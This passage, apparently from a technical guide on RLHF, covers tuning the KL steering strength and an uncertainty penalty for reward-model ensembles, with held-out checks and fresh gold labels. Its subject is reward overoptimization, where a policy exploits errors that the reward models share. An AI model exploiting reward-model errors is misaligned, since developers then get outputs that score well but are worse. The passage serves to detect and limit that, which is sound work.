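with the covariance taken under the current tilt and averaged over prompts. Raising λ therefore helps as long as the more uncertain of the steered responses have lower gold rewards. At the best pair of settings, unless one of them is at a limit, the gold reward has zero covariance with both μ and σ.

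Wang and colleagues note that when they calibrate their pool, the average gold reward may have no finite maximum. This happens, for example, when 10% of prompts share the error in the table. They include an optional term that discourages very large weights. Researchers who train against ensembles usually try only a few penalty weights. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* chose the weight on its variance penalty from 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and Bukharin and colleagues chose the weight on their standard-deviation penalty from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

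The two numbers need tuning together, because a more reliable reward allows stronger steering. Ramé and colleagues found that the best KL coefficient was lower, meaning a higher β, for the merged reward model than for a single one. Eisenstein and colleagues describe KL regularization and more robust reward models as complementary.

To avoid the optimizer's curse, the developer should compare the chosen settings with the best unpenalized β on prompts that weren't used for tuning. If the difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.07. Detecting a gain of 0.09 at two standard errors takes about 500 prompts. The penalty produced a gain of that size for Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest pretrain ensemble.

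Responses drawn from the reference model include few of the extreme ones that a large β favors, so the last check needs fresh gold labels on responses drawn from the chosen tilt. If these responses are worse than the calibration predicted, the fix depends on their σ. If σ is unusually high, the developer should raise λ. If σ is ordinary, the reward models share the error, and the developer has to lower β or train on the new labels.
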